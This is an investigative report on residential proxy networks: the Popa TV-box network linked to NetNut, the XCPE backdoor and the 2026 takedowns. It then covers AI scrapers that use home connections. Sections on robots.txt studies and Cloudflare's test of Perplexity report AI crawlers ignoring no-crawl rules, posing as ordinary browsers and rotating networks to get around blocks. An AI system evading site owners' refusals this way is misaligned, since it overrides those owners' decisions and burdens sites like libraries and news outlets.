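One domain used by Popa's operators is linked to a NetNut executive. In July 2025, Google, HUMAN Security and Trend Micro disrupted Badbox 2.0, a botnet closely associated with Vo1d, and most of Popa's control domains went down. Somebody immediately registered several dozen replacements. Popa's operators also used an older domain in the name of a company called Ninjatech. Ninjatech's founder, Moishi Kramer, is NetNut's vice-president of research and development and, according to his LinkedIn profile, designed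 NetNut's architecture.

Kramer told Krebs on Security that Ninjatech had closed about five years earlier, when it sold an SDK named Popa. He said the SDK used a small part of a device's bandwidth and ran only after the app containing it had the user's consent. According to Kramer, other companies, including resellers, had since bought or licensed the code, and he had no control over how they changed or used it. He said that neither he nor NetNut built, operated or maintained the system that researchers call Popa, and that he did not control the Ninjatech domain or know who had registered the newer domains.

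His reply establishes where the software came from but not who was running it in 2026. Companies do sell code, and they can transfer a domain with it. A contract or the name of a buyer would support his account, but Krebs on Security does not report that he gave either. On its own, the Ninjatech domain is therefore strong evidence of Popa's origin but only moderate evidence that NetNut was still involved.

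Qurium found the same family of SDK in RoboVPN, a consumer VPN from a business unit named CyberKick that later became part of Alarum. This links the code to Alarum more directly than Kramer's defunct company does. However, CyberKick could have licensed the SDK like anyone else, so the finding doesn't show that Alarum controlled the television boxes.

The most direct evidence is the traffic. Synthient analyzed the Popa SDK and found that it carried requests Synthient associated with NetNut. It concluded with "high confidence" that Popa devices were forwarding traffic from NetNut's customers, then made the stronger claim that this was proof "without a shadow of a doubt". *#Op NutCracker* reports that Qurium's researchers deliberately infected a large number of Android devices and documented how they became part of the proxy network. This test is more convincing than domain records because the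 researchers could observe the devices directly instead of inferring a connection from registrations.

The traffic is strong evidence that NetNut sold access to these homes, but even a perfect traffic test would be weaker evidence that it operated the botnet. A proxy company can sell connections through devices that somebody else controls, so NetNut's customers could have used Popa boxes that a third party was running. Qurium wrote in June that no single technical observation was enough to establish who was responsible, but that its findings together suggested "a close relationship" between Popa and NetNut.

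On 2 July, Google Threat Intelligence Group went further, treating NetNut and Popa as two names for one network. It says it confirmed that NetNut recruits devices by distributing SDKs for televisions and streaming boxes. It also found NetNut plugins made for Badbox 2.0 and other large botnets. Google could observe the network independently because NetNut's operators had been using Google accounts to control devices. It published little of the underlying data, so outsiders cannot fully verify its conclusion.

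### How large Popa was

Three organizations published estimates within two weeks of one another, and each counted something different:

| Organization | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Devices in NetNut's network | At least 2 million |
| Lumen | IP addresses seen in Popa each day | 1.5 to 2.5 million |
| Nokia Deepfield | Sources seen in 24 hours at 26 of at least 359 relay servers | 750,000 |

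Google's and Lumen's figures are compatible. Changes in home IP addresses inflate Lumen's count only slightly over a single day, while two boxes in one home share an address, which lowers the count. The two companies also measured slightly different things, since NetNut had exit nodes on Windows computers as well.

Nokia's count suggests a much larger network. Jérôme Meyer, a security researcher at Nokia Deepfield, told Krebs on Security that he was monitoring only a small part of Popa's relay servers. If the other relays were equally busy and no device used more than one, the network would have more than 10 million devices.

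Meyer's other figures suggest this estimate is too high. He estimated that each relay handled 35,000 to 60,000 clients at once. For 26 relays, that is 910,000 to 1.56 million connections at any moment, more than the 750,000 sources he saw in a whole day. Some boxes were probably connected to several relays, so multiplying up from 26 relays would count them more than once. Several boxes sharing one address could also explain part of the difference. Two million is the safer figure, though nobody has reconciled it with Nokia's.

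Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research division, argued that Popa was worrying mainly because so many companies resold NetNut's network that its addresses turned up in proxy services throughout the industry. He considered its size less important. Popa was smaller than IPIDEA, which had once offered nearly 10 million devices a day.

### Whether anyone asked the owners

Synthient examined more than 20 publishers that distributed genuine versions of Popa and did not see any of them ask for consent. The newest builds, about three months old in June, could show a consent request before installing the proxy component, but some versions could not.

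Synthient's result doesn't show what share of all Popa devices had joined without consent, because the publishers it examined may not have been typical and some had far more users than others. But if a quarter of all publishers had asked users for consent, a random sample of 20 would include none of them only about once in 300 tries. The finding makes it hard to believe that consent was normal on the network.

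Kramer's statement that the SDK ran only after the app had obtained consent may still describe the design accurately. That design depends on the app maker to ask for consent and on the SDK's owner to check that it did. Mellowtel's browser extensions had the same weakness until outsiders complained. People who used Popa apps to watch pirated video were relying on publishers who already ignored the rights of film studios and broadcasters, and who were unlikely to have been careful about the rights of viewers.

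Alarum rejected the Synthient and Qurium reports, saying they contained "demonstrably inaccurate assertions and flawed deductions rather than verified facts", but in the passages that Krebs on Security quotes, it did not identify any specific errors. It also objected to the word "botnet", saying the SDKs only shared bandwidth and did not compromise the devices or turn them into "malware-controlled systems". It said NetNut placed "significant emphasis" on notice and consent.

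The objection is partly fair, since Popa was not built to attack websites or destroy data, and an SDK that does the same work with the owner's consent is legal in many places. But whether Popa was a botnet depends on whether the owners had consented, not on how little the software does. Alarum offered no figures or examples to counter Synthient's.

### NetNut's checks on its customers

Alarum also said that NetNut carried out KYC checks and further due diligence on its customers, monitored for misuse, and used technical measures to detect it. Spur had reported on 8 June that NetNut required no corporate verification or meaningful KYC, so a private individual could sign up, pay and start sending traffic. Spur considered NetNut's promise to accept "verified corporations only" to be marketing aimed at the organizations that supplied it with bandwidth.

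Spur was writing about addresses that NetNut obtained from internet providers and other partner networks, in addition to its supply from television boxes. Some of these belonged to institutions whose users had never opted in. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, lists this as a second allegation, alongside the weak checks. A student or employee on such a network would not have seen a consent screen or had an app they could delete.

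Both accounts of the checks could be partly true. NetNut might have investigated only large accounts, or looked at customers only after something went wrong. In June, anyone could have tried the process that Spur describes, whereas Alarum did not say how many applicants NetNut had refused. The technical monitoring that Alarum mentions is harder to assess from outside.

Resellers checked customers even less than NetNut, which might at least have assigned a customer an account manager. Spur reported that resellers typically performed no KYC, and that a throwaway email address and $5 in cryptocurrency were enough to buy access to NetNut's addresses. Resellers could therefore make any vetting by NetNut ineffective, as IAPS Security had done with Luminati's.

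In one week of June 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw 316 threat groups, including criminal and espionage groups, using suspected NetNut exit nodes. In one week of January it had seen more than 550 using IPIDEA. NetNut had perhaps a fifth as many devices as IPIDEA, so it was if anything more popular with these groups for its size. The comparison is rough, because Google could not confirm which devices belonged to NetNut and many of the groups may have bought access through a reseller.

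### The seizure and the shutdown

On 2 July, a notice from the FBI and the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority replaced NetNut's homepage. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the FBI and its industry partners seized hundreds of domains. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices, while Lumen and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malicious networks, disrupted other parts of the system.

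The effect soon showed in Popa's traffic, which Qurium was monitoring. The traffic began to fall shortly before 16:00 UTC and dropped most steeply within the following half hour. By the next day, Qurium estimated that 60 percent of the infected devices had lost their connection to the network. Major parts of NetNut's infrastructure were still running, mainly in European data centres.

On 4 July, Alarum announced a several-day pause in traffic through the affected services as a precaution while it investigated. Soon afterwards, according to Qurium, the service that registers new Popa devices went down and every Popa server Qurium had identified stopped routing traffic.

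The timing is further evidence of a link, since a botnet unconnected to NetNut would have had no reason to stop when NetNut did. It isn't conclusive, because someone had disabled the Ninjatech domain earlier on 4 July, and Popa might have failed because of the continuing action against it. Some Chinese resellers were also still active during the shutdown, which suggests that Alarum's decision did not control everything.

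Alarum said on 3 July that neither the FBI nor any other authority had formally contacted it or NetNut. Globes' *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that agents had been looking into possible connections between NetNut and Popa for more than a year. Both statements can be true, because investigators often don't contact a company before seizing its domains. Alarum's lawyer, Omer Weiss, said the company would cooperate fully and help hold accountable anyone who had misused its infrastructure.

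In an update on 13 July, Alarum Technologies (2026) said it still did not know "the exact root cause of the disruption". By then Google had publicly listed the steps it had taken against NetNut, and the FBI had seized Alarum's website. The company may have meant that it did not know which actions had broken which services, or its lawyers may have advised it to admit nothing. It had hired outside forensic experts, who were examining whether third parties had misused the network and whether Alarum's own operations had problems, but they had reached no final conclusions.

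The same update set out cuts that would affect about a third of the workforce through possible dismissals and unpaid leave. Alarum wanted to restart the service, but only after a documented legal, technical and compliance review. The company did not promise to exclude the television boxes from a restarted network or mention contacting their owners.

Five weeks before the seizure, Alarum had reported a 64 percent rise in quarterly revenue, to $11.7 million. Its American shares lost about two-thirds of their value in the week to 8 July. After the first falls, Globes put the company's value at about 50 million shekels, 96 percent below its 2024 peak.

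Some of those investors have filed a proposed class action in the federal court in New Jersey, accusing Alarum and several of its executives of breaking US securities law. According to Robbins Geller, a law firm seeking clients for the case, the suit alleges that they misled shareholders by concealing illegal activity at NetNut. The suit covers people who bought the shares between 20 March 2025 and 2 July 2026, according to Scott+Scott's *Alarum Technologies Ltd*. Investors had until 5 October to ask the court to appoint them as lead plaintiff, and there is no reported ruling on the claims.

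The suit could establish what Alarum's managers knew about Popa, because the plaintiffs would have to show that the managers' statements were false. The households whose broadband and electricity NetNut sold stand to gain nothing from it. No criminal charge against Alarum, NetNut or Kramer appears in the accounts of the seizure.

### XCPE: malware from the manufacturer

With Popa, responsibility is hard to assign because app publishers, box sellers and proxy companies were all involved. Google considers XCPE a simpler case. On 2 November 2026, it announced that it and several partners had dismantled the botnet the previous week. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) states with high confidence that Videostrong, which makes Android devices for itself and for other brands, developed and ran the botnet on purpose to make money.

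XCPE was a backdoor, a hidden way to control a device after its sale. Google says that Videostrong sold access to it to criminal groups, who loaded their own software onto the boxes. Some of that software ran hidden advertisements to collect fees, some installed further malware, and some turned the boxes into exit nodes. Zorz (2026), in *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it*, adds that it collected account details and that the operators could take live screenshots and enter keystrokes. The boxes' owners faced a more direct threat to their privacy than researchers had documented with Kimwolf.

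Deleting the app did not remove XCPE, because it reinstalled itself after a restart from a protected part of the device's storage. It also switched off Google's Play Protect scanner. It erased the records of what the user had agreed to, so anyone who later examined the device might be unable to tell whether the user had consented.

Google estimates that the action also cut off at least 10 million devices other than XCPE boxes. The criminal groups had infected these in other ways but controlled them through the same servers. An unknown share were used for advertising fraud instead of proxy traffic. Ben Brundage, Synthient's founder, thought the figure of 1.3 million for XCPE was "highly conservative".

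Even a careful shopper could easily have bought one of these boxes. Google requires manufacturers to pass compatibility and security tests, but Videostrong got around them by loading the malware only after a customer first switched the device on. Checking that a box is certified, as Google advises, still helps people avoid the no-name boxes that Popa and Kimwolf relied on, but it would not have protected them from XCPE. Google has since tightened its checks and banned Videostrong from making certified devices or supplying software for them.

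Synthient found the same malware in boxes sold under the MECOOL brand by Skyworth Technology, a publicly traded Chinese company. Sales had risen sharply after Linus Tech Tips, a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers, endorsed the boxes in 2023, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

### Familiar proxy companies on infected boxes

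According to Google's report, infected boxes routinely downloaded SDKs from proxy companies including NetNut, Honeygain, EarnFM, Traffmonetizer and GaGaNode. Spur had already found the SDK of Honeygain, an Oxylabs subsidiary, in television apps. Brundage told Krebs on Security that Videostrong's malware also distributed software from Grass, which pays people for their bandwidth.

This does not prove that the proxy companies knew. One of the criminal groups that bought access from Videostrong could have installed an SDK to collect the fee for each device, as Kimwolf's operators seem to have done with Plainproxies. When a researcher found Grass's software on another streaming device, the Superbox, in 2025, Grass's founder denied any affiliation with the device's maker. Oxylabs did not respond to Krebs on Security's questions about XCPE.

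The finding is most awkward for Oxylabs, because Spur had singled it out in 2025, along with Bright Data, for its careful customer checks. Those checks cover the people who buy access and cannot show whether the owner of a television box agreed to provide it. Investors seem untroubled so far. Oxylabs relaunched in October under the name Source, after the private equity firm Warburg Pincus invested $130 million at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion.

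### What a brand name conceals from a buyer

IPIDEA bought capacity from its competitors in the months after January 2026, as other proxy companies do when they lose devices in a takedown. NetNut gained many customers over the same period. Brundage told Krebs on Security that NetNut had matched IPIDEA in daily traffic, quality and price. Buyers and resellers could therefore switch easily between the two.

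Suppose an AI developer signs a contract in December 2025 with a small proxy brand that gets its exit nodes from IPIDEA. Google acts against IPIDEA in January, and the brand moves to NetNut. When NetNut goes down in July, the brand finds a third supplier. The developer's login and the company it pays stay the same, but its requests have passed through three different sets of homes. Even an honest answer about consent, given before the contract was signed, would have been out of date within two months.

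Paying for two brands doesn't necessarily provide two sources either. Many brands resold NetNut's network, and an XCPE box could download several companies' SDKs. A developer who left one supplier because of how it treated device owners might have kept using the same television box through the next supplier.

Google did not name the brands it believes were reselling NetNut, so those brands' customers have no public list to help them check whether their requests went through Popa devices.

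### What takedowns achieve

A takedown usually leaves the proxy software on the devices, so the network's operators can recover if the devices accept new servers. Popa's operators did this in 2025, replacing their lost domains almost immediately and keeping the network running for another year.

The July 2026 action did more damage, perhaps partly because NetNut belonged to a listed company, Alarum. Alarum had to inform its shareholders and pay its staff, and could not easily continue under another name. It chose to pause the network, which the seizures had only partly disabled. Kimwolf's anonymous operators were not under this pressure, and their botnet grew back within days of an earlier attempt to shut it down.

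Takedowns do less to reduce demand. The customers who moved to NetNut after January had to find another supplier in July, and Google has concluded that it must act against several connected companies at once. The operation against XCPE came closer to this approach, since Google also targeted the control servers of more than a dozen other malware families that the backdoor had delivered. Gavin Reid, the head of security at HUMAN, argued that such joint actions raise the cost of running these networks and reduce the incentive to build them. That is plausible, but it is too soon to tell whether prices have risen or criminals have given up.

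Repairing the proxy services has had a more visible effect on attacks. After Synthient showed how Kimwolf spread through home networks, dozens of proxy companies fixed the weakness. Krebs on Security reports that this helped break the botnet into smaller pieces whose attacks were much easier to handle. The repairs protect the other devices in a home but do not stop the original box from relaying strangers' traffic. Owners of Popa and XCPE boxes still have to find out that they have one and unplug it.

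## Websites scraped through home connections

On 14 May 2026, someone began copying the English-language site of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ), a non-profit in Jordan that trains and supports journalists. The site received 3,593,003 requests from 1,340,761 IP addresses in more than 200 countries in about 23 hours, according to Qurium's *Opaque Scrapers Hiding in the Crowd*. Qurium, which hosts the site, reports a total of more than 1.4 million addresses across this and a second scraping of its clients that month.

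ARIJ has published hundreds of investigations, but the scraper made 1.75 million separate visits to its site, far more than it needed to copy the text. A single crawler loading one page every 30 seconds could have copied a thousand pages in under nine hours. Either the software was very carelessly built or its operator wanted something other than the text.

Nobody has identified the customer. Qurium first suspected that the traffic came from addresses borrowed inside internet providers' networks, and in June it traced the scraping to Popa, the television-box software that researchers link to NetNut. NetNut did not answer Qurium's two enquiries in May. There is no direct evidence that an AI developer was involved, and the network had many other uses. *The Uncomfortable Truth Behind Ethical Web Scraping* reports that Qurium's researchers later joined Popa as an exit node, recorded more than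 ten million requests, and found mass account registration, automated ticket buying and what looked like spam.

### Why a limit on each address fails

If ARIJ had limited each address to 100 requests an hour, which is more than most readers need, a scraper with one address would have taken about four years to make 3.59 million requests. The limit would have barely affected the actual scraper, which averaged 2.7 requests per address over the whole day. About 76 percent of the addresses appeared for only one visit.

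A stricter limit would not have helped much. If ARIJ had allowed each address one request per day, 1.34 million requests would still have got through, and any reader who opened a second article would have been blocked. Counting neighbouring addresses together would also have failed, because the traffic came from 368,362 blocks of up to 256 addresses, an average of fewer than ten requests per block.

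Requests to the site averaged 43 a second and peaked at 368, so its operators could see that something was wrong, but not which visitors to block. Much of the traffic came from Vietnam, Brazil and India, but Qurium warns that blocking whole countries or large internet providers would shut out real readers, especially where access to news is already fragile. Qurium estimates that scrapers and other automated visitors account for at least a quarter of its clients' traffic and processing costs.

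### Libraries, archives and Wikipedia

Universities keep free copies of their researchers' papers in online repositories, which often run on small budgets. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members in April 2025 and received 66 responses, two-thirds of them from North America and Europe (Shearer and Walk, 2025, *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*). More than 90 percent of respondents said they encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week, and many reported slowdowns and outages, according to Krebs on Security.

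Repositories with a bot problem had more reason to answer, so the figure probably overstates the share of all repositories affected. But a separate survey of museums, libraries and archives had a similar result. Of 43 institutions, 39 had seen traffic rise in the past year and 27 had identified AI bots as the cause, according to NISO (2025), a standards body for libraries and publishers. Many had not noticed the increase until it overwhelmed their servers.

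These results do not show how much of the traffic came through home connections. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, which follows research policy in Canada, describes bots that change their browser names at random and get stuck in loops, requesting thousands of links that lead nowhere. Bots on rented servers can also behave this way.

In April 2025, Baptiste, a volunteer for OpenWrt, free software for home routers, told colleagues that requests from a huge number of residential addresses, mostly in Brazil, had overloaded the project's wiki. Some were labeled as coming from Windows 98 computers. In *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, Baptiste was "pretty certain" that AI companies were paying for the connections, but offered no proof of who was paying. A year later, Wikipedia's engineers held a session on the same problem at their annual hackathon. Wikimedia's session description,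 *Dr Strangebot, or how I learned not to worry* (2026), calls residential proxies a "novel challenge" and attributes the problem to scrapers driven mostly by the AI boom.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that its bandwidth use had risen by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of bots. A bot's visit also tends to cost more to serve than a person's. Readers mostly want popular pages, which the foundation stores as copies in data centres around the world. Bots request pages of all kinds, including the software developers' bug tracker, so the main servers have to handle more of their requests.

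Repositories also suffer because so many companies copy the same pages separately. Brendan O'Connell of the Directory of Open Access Journals, quoted by Krebs on Security, says thousands of well-funded companies are now building their own scrapers to train AI models.

The complaints have continued through 2026. Stroshane (2026) writes in *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* that the American Library Association has received reports of bots running automated searches of library catalogues. In November, Maimann (2026) reported in *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* that scrapers were slowing or crashing academic library sites.

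Bots can also distort a site's records of who uses it. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026) runs a public collection of data for aid workers and judges the collection's usefulness mainly by web traffic. It says the surge in bots has made usefulness harder to judge. Analysts can exclude crawlers that identify themselves from the traffic count, but they may mistake a scraper on a home connection for an aid worker.

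### What robots.txt can do about an unnamed visitor

The rules in a robots.txt file can apply to a particular crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, or to all bots. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells scraping services, found that 12.7 percent of leading sites refused AI crawlers by name and another 27.2 percent refused all bots.

A site's rule for GPTBot does not cover a scraper that identifies itself as Chrome. A rule for all bots does, but the site's owner cannot tell when the scraper has broken it, because its visits look much the same as a person's in the server's records. The owner therefore does not know which company to complain to or which crawler to block.

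The names that crawlers give are not reliable either. *terms.txt* points out that robots.txt provides no way to check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot. An owner who refuses every bot just to keep pages out of AI training may also remove them from search results, because more than a third of identified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes.

### How often crawlers obey

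The most careful test of whether bots obey robots.txt took place at Duke University in early 2025. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt file on one busy university site every two weeks. They began with the site's usual, permissive file. They then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, next asked most bots to keep to one section of the site, and finally asked most bots to stay out entirely. They calculated the share of each bot's requests that obeyed the rule.

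Average compliance fell from 62 percent for the delay to 31 percent for the single section and 26 percent for the full ban. Individual bots varied widely:

| Name the bot gave | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
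| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome (open-source tool) | 4% | 28% | 1% |

These figures come from a single site and some bots made few visits, so small differences mean little. The researchers also found signs that some bots were posing as well-known crawlers, which would make honest companies look worse. Still, the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data stayed out when told to. HeadlessChrome, a browser with no visible window that many scrapers use, almost never stayed out.

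The delay test can also miss scraping that is spread across many home connections. The researchers timed the gap between requests from the same address, and counted an address that appeared only once as compliant. A bot that used a new home connection for every request would have scored 100 percent, however fast it scraped.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) covers many more sites but does less to separate causes. TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI companies for access, found that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 13 percent of their requests in the second quarter of 2025. That figure rose to 30 percent by the fourth quarter, according to Digiday. PPC Land reports about 15 percent for the first half of 2026, but this figure covers only Europe and only bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions, so it does not show that compliance improved.

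OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, complied with robots.txt much less in TollBit's data than it did at Duke. In the first half of 2026, it reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had refused it by name. Its behaviour may have changed in the year between the two. TollBit also counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, regardless of what the bot's operator has promised, and some AI companies argue that robots.txt should not apply when a user has asked for the page.

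A later study from Duke and two other universities looked for scrapers that hide their names. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about invented people and companies. The sites gave each scraper slightly different facts, such as that a woman called Alice came from New York or that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated facts that only one scraper had received, that scraper had probably supplied them. The researchers ignored matches based on a single fact, since a chatbot could have guessed it.

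Of the eighteen chatbots that returned usable answers, six repeated facts that the sites had shown only to visitors with ordinary browser names. Moonshot AI's Kimi drew on so many different browser names that the researchers suspected an attempt to avoid bot detection. Ten chatbots repeated facts collected by a search engine's crawler, which in several cases belonged to another company. A site owner who blocks every known AI crawler may therefore still supply content to chatbots through Google or Brave.

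The researchers then took half the sites offline and used robots.txt to tell all bots to keep out of the rest. Twelve chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Seiden and colleagues caution that this does not prove anyone violated robots.txt, because the chatbots could have used copies made earlier. Their results concern the names scrapers gave, so they do not show that any of these companies used home connections.

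### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known accusation against a single AI company is Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025). Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity, an AI search service, could still describe their pages after they had blocked both of its crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare's engineers registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to forbid all bots, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's crawlers. Cloudflare reported that Perplexity still described the sites' contents in detail when asked about them.

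Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second crawler visited the site while posing as Chrome on a Mac. It used addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between networks. Cloudflare attributed three to six million requests a day to this crawler, in addition to 20 to 25 million from the declared one. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

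Perplexity replied that it had done nothing deceptive. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) argues that its software fetches a page only when a user's question requires it, and does not store the page or train on it. It compares this to Google, which also lets some user-requested fetches override robots.txt. Perplexity said the three to six million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

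If that is right, Cloudflare overstated the hidden traffic at least 65-fold. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, did not publish enough data for outsiders to check. But Perplexity did not explain in its reply how it could describe brand-new sites that had blocked its crawlers. It may have reached them through its occasional use of BrowserBase, in which case some of its requests did get around a block. Its argument about users is a reasonable objection to applying robots.txt, which was written for crawlers. The argument is less convincing against a firewall rule, since the site's owner had refused Perplexity specifically.

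The test did not show that Perplexity used residential proxies. Cloudflare does not mention them, and a scraper can change addresses and networks by switching between cloud companies. BrowserBase, which Perplexity admits using, is a cloud service. Cloudflare could presumably see whether the addresses belonged to consumer internet providers, so its silence is slight evidence that most did not.

### What the defences cost

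Some sites now give suspicious visitors a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, before showing them a page. Challenges can work against proxies because they do not depend on the visitor's address alone. Cloudflare says the hidden crawler it attributed to Perplexity failed its challenges. PatronView is a database of charitable donors with 1.5 million pages. Its *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that the owner counted 214 bot page loads for every human one and that visitors solved only 0.24 percent of CAPTCHAs. The low solve rate suggests the challenges stopped a great many bots, but it does not show how many readers gave up.

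Amazon's search crawler was easier for PatronView's owner to deal with because it identified itself. It had been fetching 117,000 pages a day without ever sending the site a visitor, and the owner blocked it.

A login is harder to get past, but it conflicts with the purpose of a public collection. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that museums and libraries in the 2025 survey were reluctant to require one. They doubted it would work for long and worried it would put off people they wanted to reach. They also feared that the cost of staying online would keep rising until they could no longer afford it.

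Publishers would rather be paid, so TollBit and others send AI crawlers to a page that offers access for a fee. TollBit recorded a roughly 360 percent rise in visits to its page between the first and second quarters of 2025. This can work only with crawlers a site recognises, and AI developers have less reason to pay publishers as proxies become cheaper and harder to detect.

Cloudflare and others want crawlers to prove their identity with a digital signature. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. ChatGPT's agent already signs its requests. Signatures would stop other scrapers from posing as GPTBot, but they wouldn't identify scrapers that don't sign. To keep those out, sites would have to block unsigned visitors they suspect of being automated, including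 some people and small research projects.

Blocking every bot would keep a repository online, but fewer people would find its papers, because most readers arrive through search engines and other automated indexes. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots*, which presents COAR's advice, says repositories need to stay open to friendly bots while defending themselves against aggressive ones.

### The case for open pages

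Many people who dislike aggressive scraping still think public pages should be open to machines. Tori Noble points out in Techdirt, a technology news and opinion site, that automated access helps journalists investigate discrimination, researchers find security flaws and shoppers compare prices. She accepts that AI bots can knock sites offline and that some owners cannot afford better servers. Perplexity makes a more self-interested version of the argument, warning of a "two-tiered internet" in which companies like Cloudflare decide whose software may read the web.

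The dispute has reached the US Congress. In September 2026, more than 300 media representatives went to Washington to support the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require anyone who uses a bot to visit a website to disclose who they are and why they want the information. In *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots*, Bailey and Vartanian (2026) object that the bill targets anonymity instead of the damage that abusive crawling does. They cite a prize-winning Wall Street Journal investigation in which the newspaper scraped more than 31,000 financial disclosures and found that many officials traded shares in industries their agencies regulated. A newspaper that had to announce such a project in advance might find the records harder to get.

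This is a good argument for letting some scrapers stay anonymous, but it does much less to justify what happened to ARIJ. A reporter who needs thousands of records can collect them slowly, without sending millions of requests or using people's connections without their consent. Courts are still deciding when evading a site's defences is unlawful, but even lawful evasion can harm a site.

Qurium says that if a scraper gives its name, purpose and contact details, the site's owner can allow it, refuse it or agree on terms. That would be fairer to owners, but scrapers that identify themselves are the easiest to block. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, has already lost access this way. By May 2026, more than 340 American local news sites were limiting its crawlers, according to a Nieman Lab count quoted by Techdirt. Several large publishers had said they feared that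 AI companies would take their articles from the archive's copies. An AI developer using residential proxies could still try to fetch those articles from the newspapers' own sites, but the archive would have no copies if a newspaper closed.

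## What is known about AI companies as customers

Website owners cannot see who pays for the scrapers that reach them through home connections, so the best evidence about the buyers comes from Alarum Technologies, which owns the proxy seller NetNut and has to report its results to shareholders. During 2025, Alarum told shareholders that companies building large AI models had become its main source of growth. In its results, Alarum does not name these customers or say how much of their data was collected through home connections.

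### What Alarum told its investors

Alarum's revenue reached $13.0 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $7.2 million a year earlier. Its chief financial officer, Shai Avnit, told investors that one large AI customer had paid about $3.5 million of this, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Alarum Technologies Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). That is 27 percent of the total and, if the customer was new that year, about 60 percent of the increase. Alarum's two largest customers together provided just over 40 percent of revenue, and its chief executive, Shachar Daniel, described both as "globally recognized brands".

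Daniel called the growth "broad-based", but Avnit said on the same call that AI customers were making up for declines elsewhere. The full-year figures support Avnit. Daniel said in March 2026 that "AI-focused products" had brought in about 30 percent of revenue in 2025, compared with around 4 percent in 2024, according to MarketBeat's *Alarum Technologies Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). Those shares imply the following amounts:

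| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused products | about $1.3 million | about $12.2 million |
| Everything else | about $30.5 million | about $28.5 million |
| Total revenue | $31.8 million | $40.7 million |

The 30 percent is the share of revenue from AI-focused products, whoever bought them. These products are datasets, custom scrapers and Website Unblocker, a tool for reaching pages on sites that block scrapers. The share would include a retailer's purchase of a dataset of competitors' prices, but not an AI developer's rental of ordinary proxy access. AI developers may therefore have provided more or less than 30 percent of revenue.

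Alarum also used the term "AI customer" loosely. Alarum Technologies (2025) listed "a major global e-commerce platform in Asia" among its large AI customers. When an analyst asked about this customer in March, Daniel talked about companies training one model after another. But an online marketplace also has ordinary commercial reasons to copy other shops' pages.

Alarum had an interest in presenting itself as an AI company, since investors were paying high prices for such companies. Its revenue figures are more trustworthy than an advertisement, because executives who mislead shareholders can be sued. The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker check on a phrase like "critical infrastructure for the world's leading AI labs", which would be hard to prove false.

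Alarum's account is most convincing where it reports problems, because a company that was merely relabelling its old customers would have had little reason to mention them. Daniel admitted that neither he nor his customers could reliably predict demand. A company developing a model might want a lot of one kind of data, such as video, and then slow down before it needed another kind. He said a two-week shift could affect a quarter's results. Such bursts fit AI training better than price comparison, which requires steady daily collection. The large AI customers also paid lower unit prices and needed more servers, which helped push Alarum's gross margin down from 75 percent in 2024 to 58.5 percent in 2025.

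### Whether the AI data came through homes

Daniel said that Alarum had added "premium residential infrastructure" in 2025, before the AI revenue it expected had arrived. Synthient and Google later concluded that NetNut's traffic ran through Popa's television boxes, which had been relaying traffic for about four years. Some data for AI models therefore quite plausibly passed through boxes whose owners had never agreed to relay it.

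However, Alarum could also supply residential-looking addresses without using a television or any other household device. It described NetNut as a "hybrid" network that included hundreds of servers at internet providers, and traffic from those servers can carry such addresses. "Residential infrastructure" could therefore mean connections through household devices or through these servers.

The amount of data doesn't show how much of it passed through consumer devices. Daniel said that Alarum's monthly volume rose from between 3 and 4 petabytes at the start of 2025 to as much as 70 at the end. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. If all 70 had passed through the two million devices that Google estimated in 2026, each device would have carried 35 GB a month, more than 20 times Bright Data's stated average. A television box on a good connection could carry that much. But many sites do not block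 data centres, and a scraper doesn't need a home connection to reach them.

The price is also hard to interpret. Alarum earned about $3.9 million a month in the last quarter of 2025, or less than six cents per gigabyte at the peak volume. The cheapest proxy service in the survey that Rijo cites advertised 49 cents per gigabyte. Either much of the data took cheaper routes, or NetNut was paying very little for its home connections.

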